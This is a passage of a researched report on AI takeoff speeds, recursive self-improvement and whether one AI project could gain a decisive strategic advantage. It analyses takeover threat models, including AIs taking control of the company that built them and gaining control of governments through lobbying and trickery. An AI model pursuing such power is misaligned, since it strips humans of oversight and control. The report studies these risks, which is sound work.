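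The real scores fit this pattern quite well. In late July, about four months after the release, the foundation recorded 30 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Three scores from two companies aren't enough to establish a trend, but they look more like steady growth in the odds than a single leap in the summer. The software around the model also affects its score, even when the model's underlying ability stays the same. On the day Astra scored 62.7 percent, it scored 99.9 percent, 37 points higher, on a second harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps track of.

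Researchers had a similar argument about language models in 2022 and 2023. Jason Wei and colleagues reported that the models did very badly at some tasks, such as some kinds of arithmetic, until they reached a certain size, and then abruptly became good at them. They called these abilities "emergent" because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that most of the suddenness came from how people scored the tests.

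Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits, and a model gets credit only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time gets the whole answer right 3 percent of the time. At 80 percent per digit it gets 33 percent of answers right, and at 95 percent it gets 77 percent. Accuracy on each digit might have been improving smoothly for years before the test score rose sharply. When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, much of the suddenness disappeared.

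Leaps explained this way can still do harm. If one digit of an account number is wrong, the money goes to the wrong place, and getting the other digits right doesn't help the customer. Likewise, an AI that plans a break-in with fifty steps might fail almost every time until it becomes very reliable at each one. Its usefulness or danger could then rise abruptly while the underlying ability improves smoothly. Someone who measured the separate steps could predict this rise, just as someone who followed the range of aircraft could have predicted the transatlantic record.

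AI may still have thresholds of this kind to cross in ordinary work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its staff's work. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### The Olympiad wager

After their long argument in 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a near-term event whose likelihood they disagreed about. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which top school students have nine hours to solve six problems. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky would win if, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest could earn a gold medal under its time limits. Christiano gave this an 8 percent chance and Yudkowsky at least 16 percent. Christiano also gave a 4 percent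 chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth under a definition he fixed in advance.

They bet credit as forecasters rather than money. Yudkowsky's probability was twice Christiano's, so he would gain one "bit" of credit if an AI won gold. Someone who had trusted the two equally might then, in principle, trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain an eighth of a bit. A commenter thought that doubling anyone's credit was far too much, since neither man had spent long on the question, and Christiano largely agreed.

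In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. OpenAI's model worked under the same rules as the students, with no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, according to an OpenAI researcher quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. Christiano confirmed that he had lost, according to a comment on the original post. Neither model solved the sixth problem, so his other prediction was correct.

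Christiano had said beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, or by somewhat less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems. But he explained that the result would be weak evidence about their main disagreement. Companies had invested little in proving theorems by computer, so the contest wouldn't test his claim that progress is smooth where many people are competing. There was also almost no earlier trend to extrapolate. Yudkowsky had first suggested several events that he thought were more likely in Christiano's version of the future than in his own, such as the world economy doubling over a four-year period before the world ends. They couldn't turn any of these into a bet that would be settled in time.

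The medal wasn't much of a jump, either. A Google system had already solved four of the six problems in the 2024 contest. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the 2025 contest had an unusual mix of problems. A coach of the American team rated the difficulty of the five solved problems at 25 or below and the sixth at 50. Google had announced in May that one of its models had solved a problem rated 30, and its 2024 system had solved one rated 40. Epoch AI concluded that the new models were more reliable than earlier ones, but that the contest had given them little chance to show new abilities.

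Yudkowsky made the better forecast of how soon AI would be good at mathematics. But someone could have made the same forecast while expecting smooth, very rapid progress, or bet against it while expecting a sudden jump in 2035.

### Thresholds that AI has not reached

A smooth record is good evidence about the range of ability AI has already covered. Between GPT-4 and the models of mid-2026, the best score on Epoch's index rose 36 points without any jump close to ten years of progress. If AI crossed important thresholds in that range, they had little effect on scores on the tests that make up the index.

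It is much weaker evidence about what happens further up. In 1935, someone extrapolating the power of explosives from the previous thousand years would have had an excellent record to rely on, but ten years later the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about two thousand. Physicists who knew about nuclear fission could have done better in the last few years before the bomb, but they would have relied on physics rather than the trend.

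The record is also too short to reveal much about rare events. Not long after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, Sempere guessed that there was a 30 percent chance that AI is a technology that jumps, and a 2 percent chance of a jump each year if it is. Even if AI is such a technology, six years would pass without a jump 89 percent of the time, so six smooth years should lower his 30 percent only to about 28. Six smooth years are stronger evidence against frequent jumps, because if the chance were 20 percent each year, a run that long without a jump would happen only about one time in four.

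Finally, the people watching may be following the wrong trend. Epoch's index records the best score of any model, and in recent years all the best models have been language models. A very different kind of AI could improve for years without affecting the index, as planes did before they could cross the Atlantic, and then overtake language models. Christiano expects people to notice such a rival early and invest in it, which is more likely if its developers publish their work. If the threshold is self-improvement, the trend to watch is how much AI speeds up AI research. Globaia reports METR's estimate, from November 2026, that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled, which is the kind of early sign we would expect if AI were approaching that threshold gradually.

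## How fast progress becomes when AI does AI research

The brain-in-a-box scenario's second assumption is that progress becomes very fast once AI is good at AI research. This could be true without any threshold. Whether it is depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find and on what the research needs besides ideas.

### The loop, one turn at a time

If a company's AI could do every part of AI research as well as its best staff, the company could run as many copies of it as would fit on its fixed number of computer chips. The copies would work on the software, which here means everything about an AI other than the hardware, such as its algorithms, training methods and data. If they found a way to run each copy on half as many chips, the company could run twice as many copies, all looking for the next improvement.

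The next improvement is harder to find, because the copies have already made the easy ones. So each round of improvements gives the company more researchers, but the next doubling also takes more work. Progress speeds up only if the number of researchers grows faster than the work needed for each doubling.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) give a toy example in which progress consists of writing research papers. One AI writes a paper a month, and two papers double the AI's efficiency, so after two months there are effectively two AIs. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the second takes two AIs three months to write six papers, and the third takes four AIs four and a half months to write eighteen, so progress slows down. If each doubling needs only 50 percent more papers than the last, the second takes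 a month and a half, later ones are quicker still, and the number of AIs becomes infinite after eight months.

They measure the returns to research with a number, r, which is how many times the software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles once. If r is 1, twice as much research makes the software twice as good. If r is 3, it makes the software eight times as good. (The growth equation from economics given earlier used the same letter for a different quantity, though in both cases 1 is the border between slowing down and speeding up.)

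To double the software, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But there are now twice as many AIs to do it. If AI does all the research and a shortage of chips never holds it up, then

time for the next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the last one

Suppose the first doubling takes six months, which is roughly how long Eth and Davidson think human researchers need today.

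| r | First four doublings (months) | Time to improve a thousandfold | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6 | 27 years | never |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years | never |
| 1.2 | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 | 3.1 years | 4.6 years |
| 3 | 6, 3.8, 2.4, 1.5 | 16 months | 16 months |

With r at 1.2, progress in the formula accelerates forever, but the software still takes more than three years to become a thousand times as good. Even with r at 3, the first three doublings take a year. The tenth takes less than three days, so the end would be as abrupt as anything Yudkowsky described, but people would have seen the research speeding up for more than a year.

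An AI research loop can accelerate without producing a takeoff in days. With r at 3, the whole climb would fit into a week only if the first doubling took about two and a half days. Anyone who expects this needs to explain why the loop would already be that fast when it starts. An enormous number of AI researchers or a jump in ability might explain it.

No real quantity becomes infinite, and software on a fixed number of chips must have some limit. As the software approaches that limit, r falls to zero, so the formula is useful only for the early doublings, while r stays close to its starting value. Martin's equation is more favorable to fast progress than any row of the table, because once self-improvement dominates, every doubling takes the same amount of work as the last.

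### Davidson's estimate in 2023

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, was an early attempt to quantify the whole process, including the years before AI can do all the research. The report is now dated, because he wrote it when he thought AI couldn't readily automate even 1 percent of the world's cognitive tasks, but a lot of later work builds on it.

He combined chips and algorithms in one quantity, effective compute. It doubles if a developer buys twice as many chips, or if better algorithms let the developer train the same AI with half as many calculations. Better software, cheaper hardware and more spending therefore all raise the effective compute in the largest training run.

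His best guess was that an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to do 20 percent of them, though he thought anything from ten times to a hundred million times was plausible. He based these estimates on comparisons with animal brains and the performance of existing models, which he described as weak evidence.

A simple calculation gave eight years for developers to cross the gap if nobody used the AIs for anything except demonstrations. Modeling human investment and its bottlenecks more carefully lengthened this to about twelve. Letting the AIs help with research on software and chips, and with the wider economy, shortened it to about five. Across many runs of the model with different guesses for each input, the median was 2.9 years. A tenth of the runs took less than 0.8 years and another tenth took more than 12.5.

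Davidson assumed in his model that AI's abilities improve continuously as developers add research and computing power. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about the report, he still gave about a 15 percent chance that a takeoff with no sudden kinks would last less than a year. In the model, takeoffs this short happen mostly when the gap is small and the largest training run uses only a small fraction of the world's chips. A developer can then cross most of the gap by using a bigger share of existing chips.

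The forecast was sensitive to how hard AGI is to build. Davidson's median guess was that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10^36 arithmetic operations, and he put the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year at about 25 percent. With a median of 10^31, he would have put it at 40 percent. If AGI is easier to build, the gap is smaller and more unused chips are available to close it, so people who expect AGI soon have some reason to expect a faster takeoff.

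Davidson acknowledged that the model leaves out data as an input, omits delays in training and deploying AI, and can't be used to predict when an AI will be able to deceive people. He also assumed that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy, which shortened his forecast.

### Forethought's estimates for software alone

In later work at Forethought, a research group, Davidson asks the narrower question of whether software progress alone would keep accelerating if the supply of chips stopped growing on the day AI became able to do all AI research.

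Eth and Davidson expected a large increase in speed at the start, whatever r is. A company that can train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it on the same chips, and perhaps millions within a few years. They guessed that software efficiency, which was doubling about every six months, might double every month or two. They added that this could fail to happen if the first AI to match human researchers needed thousands of seconds of thought to do what a person does in one, because ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people.

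What happens next depends on r, which Eth and Davidson estimated from past progress. For image recognition, Epoch AI had compared growth in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers, and its central estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its figures for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing AIs learn from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson raised their estimate to a best guess of about 1 to 4, because these figures leave out improvements made after the main training run and don't fully count new abilities.

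They lowered it again, to between 0.5 and 2, because all of this progress took place while researchers' computing power was growing. If the number of chips stayed the same, the returns might be much worse.

That range includes both accelerating and slowing progress. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If r is 2, the formula gives infinite progress in about three and a half months. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so after fifteen months the software is sixteen times as good and progress is slowing. Eth and Davidson thought an explosion "at least decently likely" but weren't confident. Their case for r above 1 depends heavily on the upward adjustments, which are based more on judgment than measurement.

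Even a fizzle could be fast for a time. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, AI software becomes about thirty times as good in its first ten months. They compared this, very roughly, with how much leading AI systems at the time improved each year from software, hardware and spending combined. The fizzle would also start from an AI that can replace its own researchers.

Forethought's longer study of August 2025 gave about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. These figures depend on how much room for improvement remains, which Forethought estimated by asking various people to guess. One author later accepted in a comment that the uncertainty about the remaining room was much wider than the simulation allowed, so more dramatic explosions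 deserved more weight.

### Chips, experiments and training runs

The most common objection is that researchers need chips for their experiments, however clever they are. By one estimate, OpenAI used only a tenth of its 2024 research computing power on the final training runs of its products, and the rest on experiments and other models. If a million new researchers had to share the same chips, they might spend most of their time waiting.

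Eth and Davidson replied that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If an improvement lets researchers train last year's model with a tenth of the computing power, they can run ten times as many experiments of that size. Small experiments can predict the results of large ones. For example, OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. A large AI workforce could also check every experiment for bugs beforehand, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and switch to kinds of research that need few chips, such as finding better ways to prompt a model.

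These replies work less well if researchers need experiments near the size of the best current models. The necessary experiments then grow as the models do, and more efficient software only offsets that growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews the attempts to measure this. In 2025, two of its co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, used changes in the relative price of researchers and chips to estimate how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but their results were inconclusive. A company could settle the question by giving its teams random amounts of staff and computing power and comparing their progress, but this would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would go with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

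Some algorithms may also be useful only with more chips. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that efficiency in the main stage of training had improved by 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times a year for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate what this could mean with a deliberately extreme formula,

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. Suppose T is 10. Raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability, from 50 to 100. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 does nothing at all, because there isn't enough computing power to make use of the better algorithms. An army of AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would be stuck at 100. The true relationship is probably much less severe, but if it leans this way, measurements of past software progress overstate what software could achieve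 alone.

Training the biggest models has also taken months of continuous computing. Eth and Davidson answered that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training becomes thirty times as efficient, they can cut the next run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to improve the model. Eth and Davidson concluded that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent one. The delay matters for the brain-in-a-box scenario because a few runs of a month or more rule out a takeoff in days, unless the AI can improve itself without a new training run.

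In reality, the supply of chips won't stop growing. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes two loops besides the software loop. In one, AI designs better chips, and in the other, it helps produce more of them. Cunningham and colleagues say a financial loop is plainly happening already, in which a company with a better AI earns more, buys more chips and trains a better AI again. They expect these wider loops to be slower than the software loop. They cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months, which is fast by the standards of most industries but would leave researchers waiting for more capacity if software were doubling every week.

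### The tasks that AI can't do

Another limit comes from whatever part of the research still needs people. Suppose AI makes nine tenths of a project instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before. The project then goes ten times as fast, and no further improvement in the first nine tenths will help. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how Claude wrote so much code at Anthropic that people's ability to review it became the constraint.

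The same arithmetic limits the speedup from partial automation. In 2023 Davidson guessed that automating 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in AI research would speed it up about 1.3 times, and automating 40 percent about 1.8 times. The gains become large only when people have little left to do, so the last stage of automation could feel abrupt even if AI takes over tasks at a steady rate. Going from half the work automated to three quarters raises the speed from 2 to 4 times the original, and going from 90 percent to 95 raises it from 10 to 20 times.

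AI may also improve some parts of an AI system much more easily than others, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to produce "growth spurts". If training a model involves two processes that cost $1 million each, and AI researchers make the first a hundred times cheaper but can't improve the second, the total falls from $2 million to $1.01 million. Training becomes less than twice as efficient, and further improvements to the first process can save at most another $10,000.

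*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can only reach the low branches. The robot brings in a lot of fruit at first, but after that the harvest depends on how high it can reach, and adding more robots doesn't change that.

METR tested agents on a real problem of this kind, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, people had made 82 improvements, which together made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each further 1 percent improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or around $2,500. It gave six AI models one of the later records, from March 2026, as a starting point and let each spend up to $10,000. The models made only small contributions. This is good evidence of how agents perform on a program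 that skilled people had already optimised heavily, with few easy improvements left. The same agents might do much better in a newer area of research.

A speed-up could also stay narrow. Companies can easily train an AI to make programs run faster because they can check the results automatically, which they can't do for a business strategy. So AI might improve much faster at mathematics and optimising algorithms while its other abilities improve at the usual rate. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration in everything. They add that a narrow system might discover something with wide effects, such as a method that lets models learn new subjects from very few examples.

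None of these limits clearly rules out fast progress. A smart enough AI may learn to do the tasks that once required people, and people will work hardest on whatever is holding up the rest. But each limit makes it less likely that the whole research loop will run as fast as its fastest part.

### AI 2027, a fast scenario with no jump

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how such an acceleration might go. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses each of its models to help build the next. With the first model's help, the company improves its algorithms 50 percent faster than people would alone. By early 2027 a successor has raised that to three times the pace of people alone.

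In March 2027 the company has an AI that writes code better than any person, and runs 200,000 copies of it. Overall progress is only four times as fast as with humans alone, because coding isn't the only thing that holds research back. By September a newer model is making a year's worth of progress every week. Superintelligence arrives around the end of the year.

In the scenario, AI goes from a modest research assistant to superintelligence in less than two years, without a single discontinuous leap. The company makes breakthroughs along the way, but with the previous model's help, and the government and a Chinese rival both have time to notice. The scenario therefore shares the second assumption of the brain in a box and drops most of the first. It is a story whose numbers are its authors' guesses, so it shows what they think could happen but isn't evidence that it will.

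In early 2026, two of AI 2027's authors compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened and found that measurable progress had gone at very roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, the superhuman coder would arrive about 35 months after publication instead of 23, in early 2028. A delay of about a year would not turn a fast takeoff into a slow one. The comparison covers only the start of the scenario, before AI is supposed to speed up AI research much, so it provides little evidence about how fast progress would become after that.

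### What the companies measured in 2026

Anthropic has published the most about how much AI helps with its research. In September 2026 it reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale behind these figures, which comes from Epoch AI and runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. "Leads" means AL4, where Claude can complete most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 percent of the work, Claude either led or did large parts of the task under close direction. Anthropic found no area in which Claude was fully autonomous.

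All of these figures come from Anthropic, which built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work, and that outsiders have no standard method for comparing companies.

The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. If the 26 percent took no time and everything else went on as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. Claude presumably speeds up much of the rest too, but supervising it takes time. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model that month, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

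Earlier figures from the company were much higher. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, reported that each engineer was adding about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Employees who answered a survey for another system card, for Claude Mythos Preview, thought that Claude made them about four times as productive. Yet the company reported less than a lasting doubling in the pace of progress due to AI. The bottlenecks described above would produce this pattern, because extra code helps only if it was needed, and more productive engineers still have to wait for experiments.

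The survey figure is weak evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an Anthropic risk report from February, cites METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. It also criticises Anthropic's argument for overlooking that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August, with most of the rise after late July. Willison guessed that staff had just gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. In July, OpenAI had reported that the share of its research computing power used to run internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Researchers wouldn't use that much computing power on agents they found useless,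 but the figures don't measure how much faster the research went.

### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether AI is now improving fast enough to keep its own progress accelerating. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue with no growth in the number of human researchers or chips. A modeler can test for this by holding both numbers fixed and checking whether each improvement brings the next one sooner.

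Under their condition, the acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities is more than 1. They set one of these, r, at 1 because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and the amount of staff and chips used in the research has grown at about the same rate.

Better algorithms increase a model's effective compute, and each 15 percent increase adds roughly one point to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Progress speeds up if a model that scores one point higher increases the company's research effort by more than 15 percent, because that is more than enough to gain the next point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research more than 15 percent more productive.

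Nobody has directly measured how much each point raises engineers' productivity, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from the survey. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. If engineers became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent. A gain of 15 percent per point would have required engineers to become about ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely too high, and conclude that the loop was not sustaining itself over this period.

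The conclusion depends heavily on r. If r were 2, the top of Eth and Davidson's range for fixed hardware, each point would need to add only about 8 percent, and the survey figure would exceed that. If the engineers had really become only twice as productive, each point would be worth about 4 percent, and r would have to be around 3.5. But r may also now be below 1, because the recent surge in computing power for coding agents means the inputs to research may be growing faster than they were when other researchers estimated the growth in efficiency.

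The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, and the latest points may be worth more than the early ones. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, since those two early models were hardly any use to them. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham called the calibration very loose and a first draft. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks and wouldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

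Progress can be very fast even when the loop falls short of the condition, because people keep adding chips, staff and money from outside. AI has improved this way so far. The point at which the loop first sustains itself might go largely unnoticed, because just above the line each doubling is only slightly quicker than the last. In the table's row for r = 1.2, for example, the climb takes years. A takeoff within months would require the loop to become much stronger than that, or to be running very quickly already when people stop being necessary.

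## What one system needs in order to outrun everyone else

In the brain-in-a-box scenario, one system outruns everyone else because a jump in capability coincides with very fast progress. The usual argument that it needs both is based on what would happen with only one of them. Very fast AI research doesn't by itself put one developer ahead of the world, because its rivals may be improving just as fast and be only a few weeks behind.

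### Removing one assumption at a time

Suppose a laboratory's AI jumps to human level, but the next big improvement takes five years. Nobody is prepared for the new AI, but they have time to respond. Other companies hire some of the laboratory's staff, study its product and work out the method. Governments can investigate, and if the AI does something alarming, they can order the laboratory to switch it off while it is still at human level.

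Now suppose AI improves smoothly but goes from human level to superintelligence in eight months. When the first superintelligence arrives, several companies already have slightly weaker AIs, which do most AI research, guard computer networks and help run armies. The superintelligence has to overcome a world full of AI that is nearly as capable.

If a jump leads straight into very fast progress, people have neither of these protections, and superintelligence arrives in a world much like today's.

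This is a good argument about the scenario as a whole, because without the jump the world would already have changed. It is weaker on who wins, because if AI improves a hundredfold in eight weeks, a rival eight weeks behind is not "nearly as capable" as the leader.

Martin accepted in the comments on *Modelling Continuous Progress* that a jump is "a sufficient, not necessary condition" for a practical discontinuity. Steep, smooth growth can also turn a lead of a few months into an unbeatable one, as it did in the calculations from his equation.

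Martin still thought the jump explained most of the disagreement about whether one project would pull ahead. In his view, Yudkowsky's colleagues expected AGI to depend on a few new insights, so they saw self-improvement as nearly all or nothing and therefore expected a single winner. But he suspected that the two camps also disagreed, perhaps by orders of magnitude, about how fast AI would improve after that. He suggested that by 2020 Yudkowsky was relying less on self-improvement and expected a local explosion whether from a jump or from fast enough smooth progress.

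### A decisive advantage from a soft takeoff

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to show that one project could win even if the critics of the brain-in-a-box scenario were mostly right. He assumed no jump, many competing projects, and a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He still thought there was a more than 30 percent chance that a single project would become able to take over the world.

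Kokotajlo started with military history, using the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 percent of the time. He claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country would have had at least a 400-point advantage over the entire world of thirty years earlier. He thought Germany in 1939 would have had such an advantage over the world of 1910. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within ten years, and he thought one new ship could, roughly speaking, have beaten all the old ones together.

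No country conquered the world, because none of the leading powers got far enough ahead of the others. On this reasoning, a country thirty years ahead could have done it. If progress is ten times as fast, a three-year lead should be enough, and if it is a hundred times as fast, a lead of a little under four months should be enough.

Kokotajlo argued that a project only has to keep secrets to get that far ahead, though people often told him it would have to invent things faster than the rest of the world combined. Suppose the world has published 900 useful ideas, the leading project has 100 more secret ones, and its closest rival has 50 of its own. The leader can use 1,000 ideas and the rival 950, so the leader finds new ones slightly faster. Everyone else together may find far more than the leader does, but no single competitor can use them all.

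Kokotajlo didn't expect spies and leaks to become 10 to 100 times as effective, because people would still work in ordinary companies and governments. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He also didn't expect the leader to have to sell its inventions quickly. The AI company DeepMind was losing something like a billion dollars a year at the time, and its parent company kept funding it. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo thought a whole economy was much harder to seal than an AI project.

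In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading AI companies stop publishing their research as progress speeds up, but keep learning from public research. The best one starts a year ahead, but leaks and sales cut its lead to six months. Kokotajlo compared that to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. That range seems to be a mistake, because multiplying six months by 10 and by 100 gives 5 to 50 years. Only the upper part of the corrected range reaches the thirty years his argument needs.

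Rivals might also pool their research to compete with the leader. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than a trade embargo, because AI progress depends on a few very able people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would itself be one project with a decisive advantage, though he admitted that this description would be a stretch if the coalition included most of the world.

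### Why leads shrink when everyone speeds up

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had mixed up two measures of a lead, the number of secret ideas and calendar time.

Suppose the leading project has ten secret ideas in a field that finds ten a year, so the others need a year to catch up. If the field starts finding 100 a year, those ten ideas put the leader only about five weeks ahead. To stay a year ahead, it would need 100 secret ideas.

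Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them keeps growing, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. This matches the case where no project shares anything, as in the calculations from Martin's equation. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The leader's lead then grows slightly in distance but shrinks a lot in time.

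He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century. A soft takeoff could still give one project a decisive advantage, but he now thought his main argument supported "something close to the opposite conclusion". Staying ahead gets harder for any one project as more projects contribute to progress.

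This correction matters less if the leader does much of the work itself. Kokotajlo thought a company with 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough. A company whose own AI takes over the research would also depend less and less on outsiders, so it might pull ahead late in a takeoff even if everyone started close together.

Kokotajlo also pointed out that a company doesn't have to defeat a country in a war, because it might gain control of the government through lobbying, activism and trickery with AI's help. He usually imagined that AIs the company had built or bought would already have taken it over. Christiano had agreed that a major country might pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, but he didn't expect this of smaller organisations. If small groups can take control of large ones, the distinction between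 countries and smaller organisations offers less protection than it seems to.

### What a one-year lead is worth

How much a lead helps depends on what else speeds up. Suppose AI makes research a hundred times as fast, and one company is a year ahead of its rivals today.

If only research becomes a hundred times as fast, rivals still need a year to hire the company's staff, steal its secrets and copy its methods. The company remains a year ahead, but that year now contains a century of progress at the old rate. If spying, hiring, copying and everything else speed up just as much, the rivals catch up in less than four days. The company makes only a year of progress at the old rate in that time, so it is no further ahead than before.

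*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* predicts that AI development will speed up more than the rest of the economy, and especially more than human society, which would make leads more valuable. Kokotajlo agreed when a reader of his review made a similar point about leaks and spying, but he wasn't sure the effect would be strong enough to offset the automatic shrinking of leads. He predicted only that a decisive advantage is probably more likely this time than in earlier periods of rapid change.

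Some kinds of copying are already very fast. A trained model is a computer file, so a thief has the leader's AI as soon as the download finishes, however much research went into it. Faster research makes such a theft more valuable but doesn't slow it down.

The scenario therefore needs both a sudden jump that catches the world unprepared and enough speed to turn a short lead into a huge gap in ability. One system could still take control after a smooth, fast takeoff, but AI would already have changed the world by then.

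### Today's leads and the length of a takeoff

According to Epoch AI's figures for 2026, the leader at the frontier of AI had changed 17 times, and the median leader stayed ahead for about seven weeks. A rival that overtakes the leader after seven weeks was at most seven weeks behind, judging by what each had released. Open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best models.

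The table compares these leads with takeoffs of three lengths. The three-year row matches the forecast by Davidson that Astral Codex Ten discusses. The table assumes that AI becomes a thousand times as good during the takeoff, which is about ten doublings, and that everyone follows the same curve. The lower figure in each range assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of time, and the higher figure assumes that each doubling takes 30 percent less time than the one before. The arithmetic is this report's own.

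| Length of takeoff | Seven weeks as a share of it | Leader's advantage over a rival seven weeks behind | Leader's advantage over an open model four months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 700% | 1,000 times | 1,000 times |
| One year | 13% | 2.5 to 28 times | 10 to 130 times |
| Three years | 4% | 1.4 to 6 times | 2 to 21 times |

Suppose a rival is seven weeks behind the leader. In a one-week takeoff, the leader finishes before the rival starts. In a three-year takeoff, the rival has a system that would have been the best in the world seven weeks earlier. In a one-year takeoff, the rival could be close behind or far behind, because most of the improvement may come in the last few weeks. Nobody knows how much military or political power a given advantage in software would bring.

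Kokotajlo's argument looks weaker given these figures. It requires a lead of at least 0.3 years, and seven weeks is less than half of that. Even if progress were 100 times faster than during the Industrial Revolution, a seven-week lead would equal only about thirteen years of progress at the Industrial Revolution's pace.

But release dates may be misleading about who is ahead. Suppose one company releases a model two weeks after finishing it, and a second company releases an equally good model seven weeks later. The second company seems to be seven weeks behind, but if it tested its model for thirteen weeks before releasing it, it finished four weeks before the first. A company might also keep its best model for its own research, and then the public would not know about the lead that matters most.

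Test scores can mislead too, since a model with an ordinary score might be unusually good at AI research. Rivals also catch up partly by studying what the leader releases, so today's short leads depend on companies still selling their best models. If the leaders stopped releasing them, as Kokotajlo imagined, the gap between their models and open ones might grow well beyond four months. The lead might still stay small if other companies had equally good unreleased models.

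### A sudden breakthrough that spreads

Even a jump followed by fast progress doesn't guarantee a single winner. The AI researcher Andrew Critch gave an example in his "flash economy" story, from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

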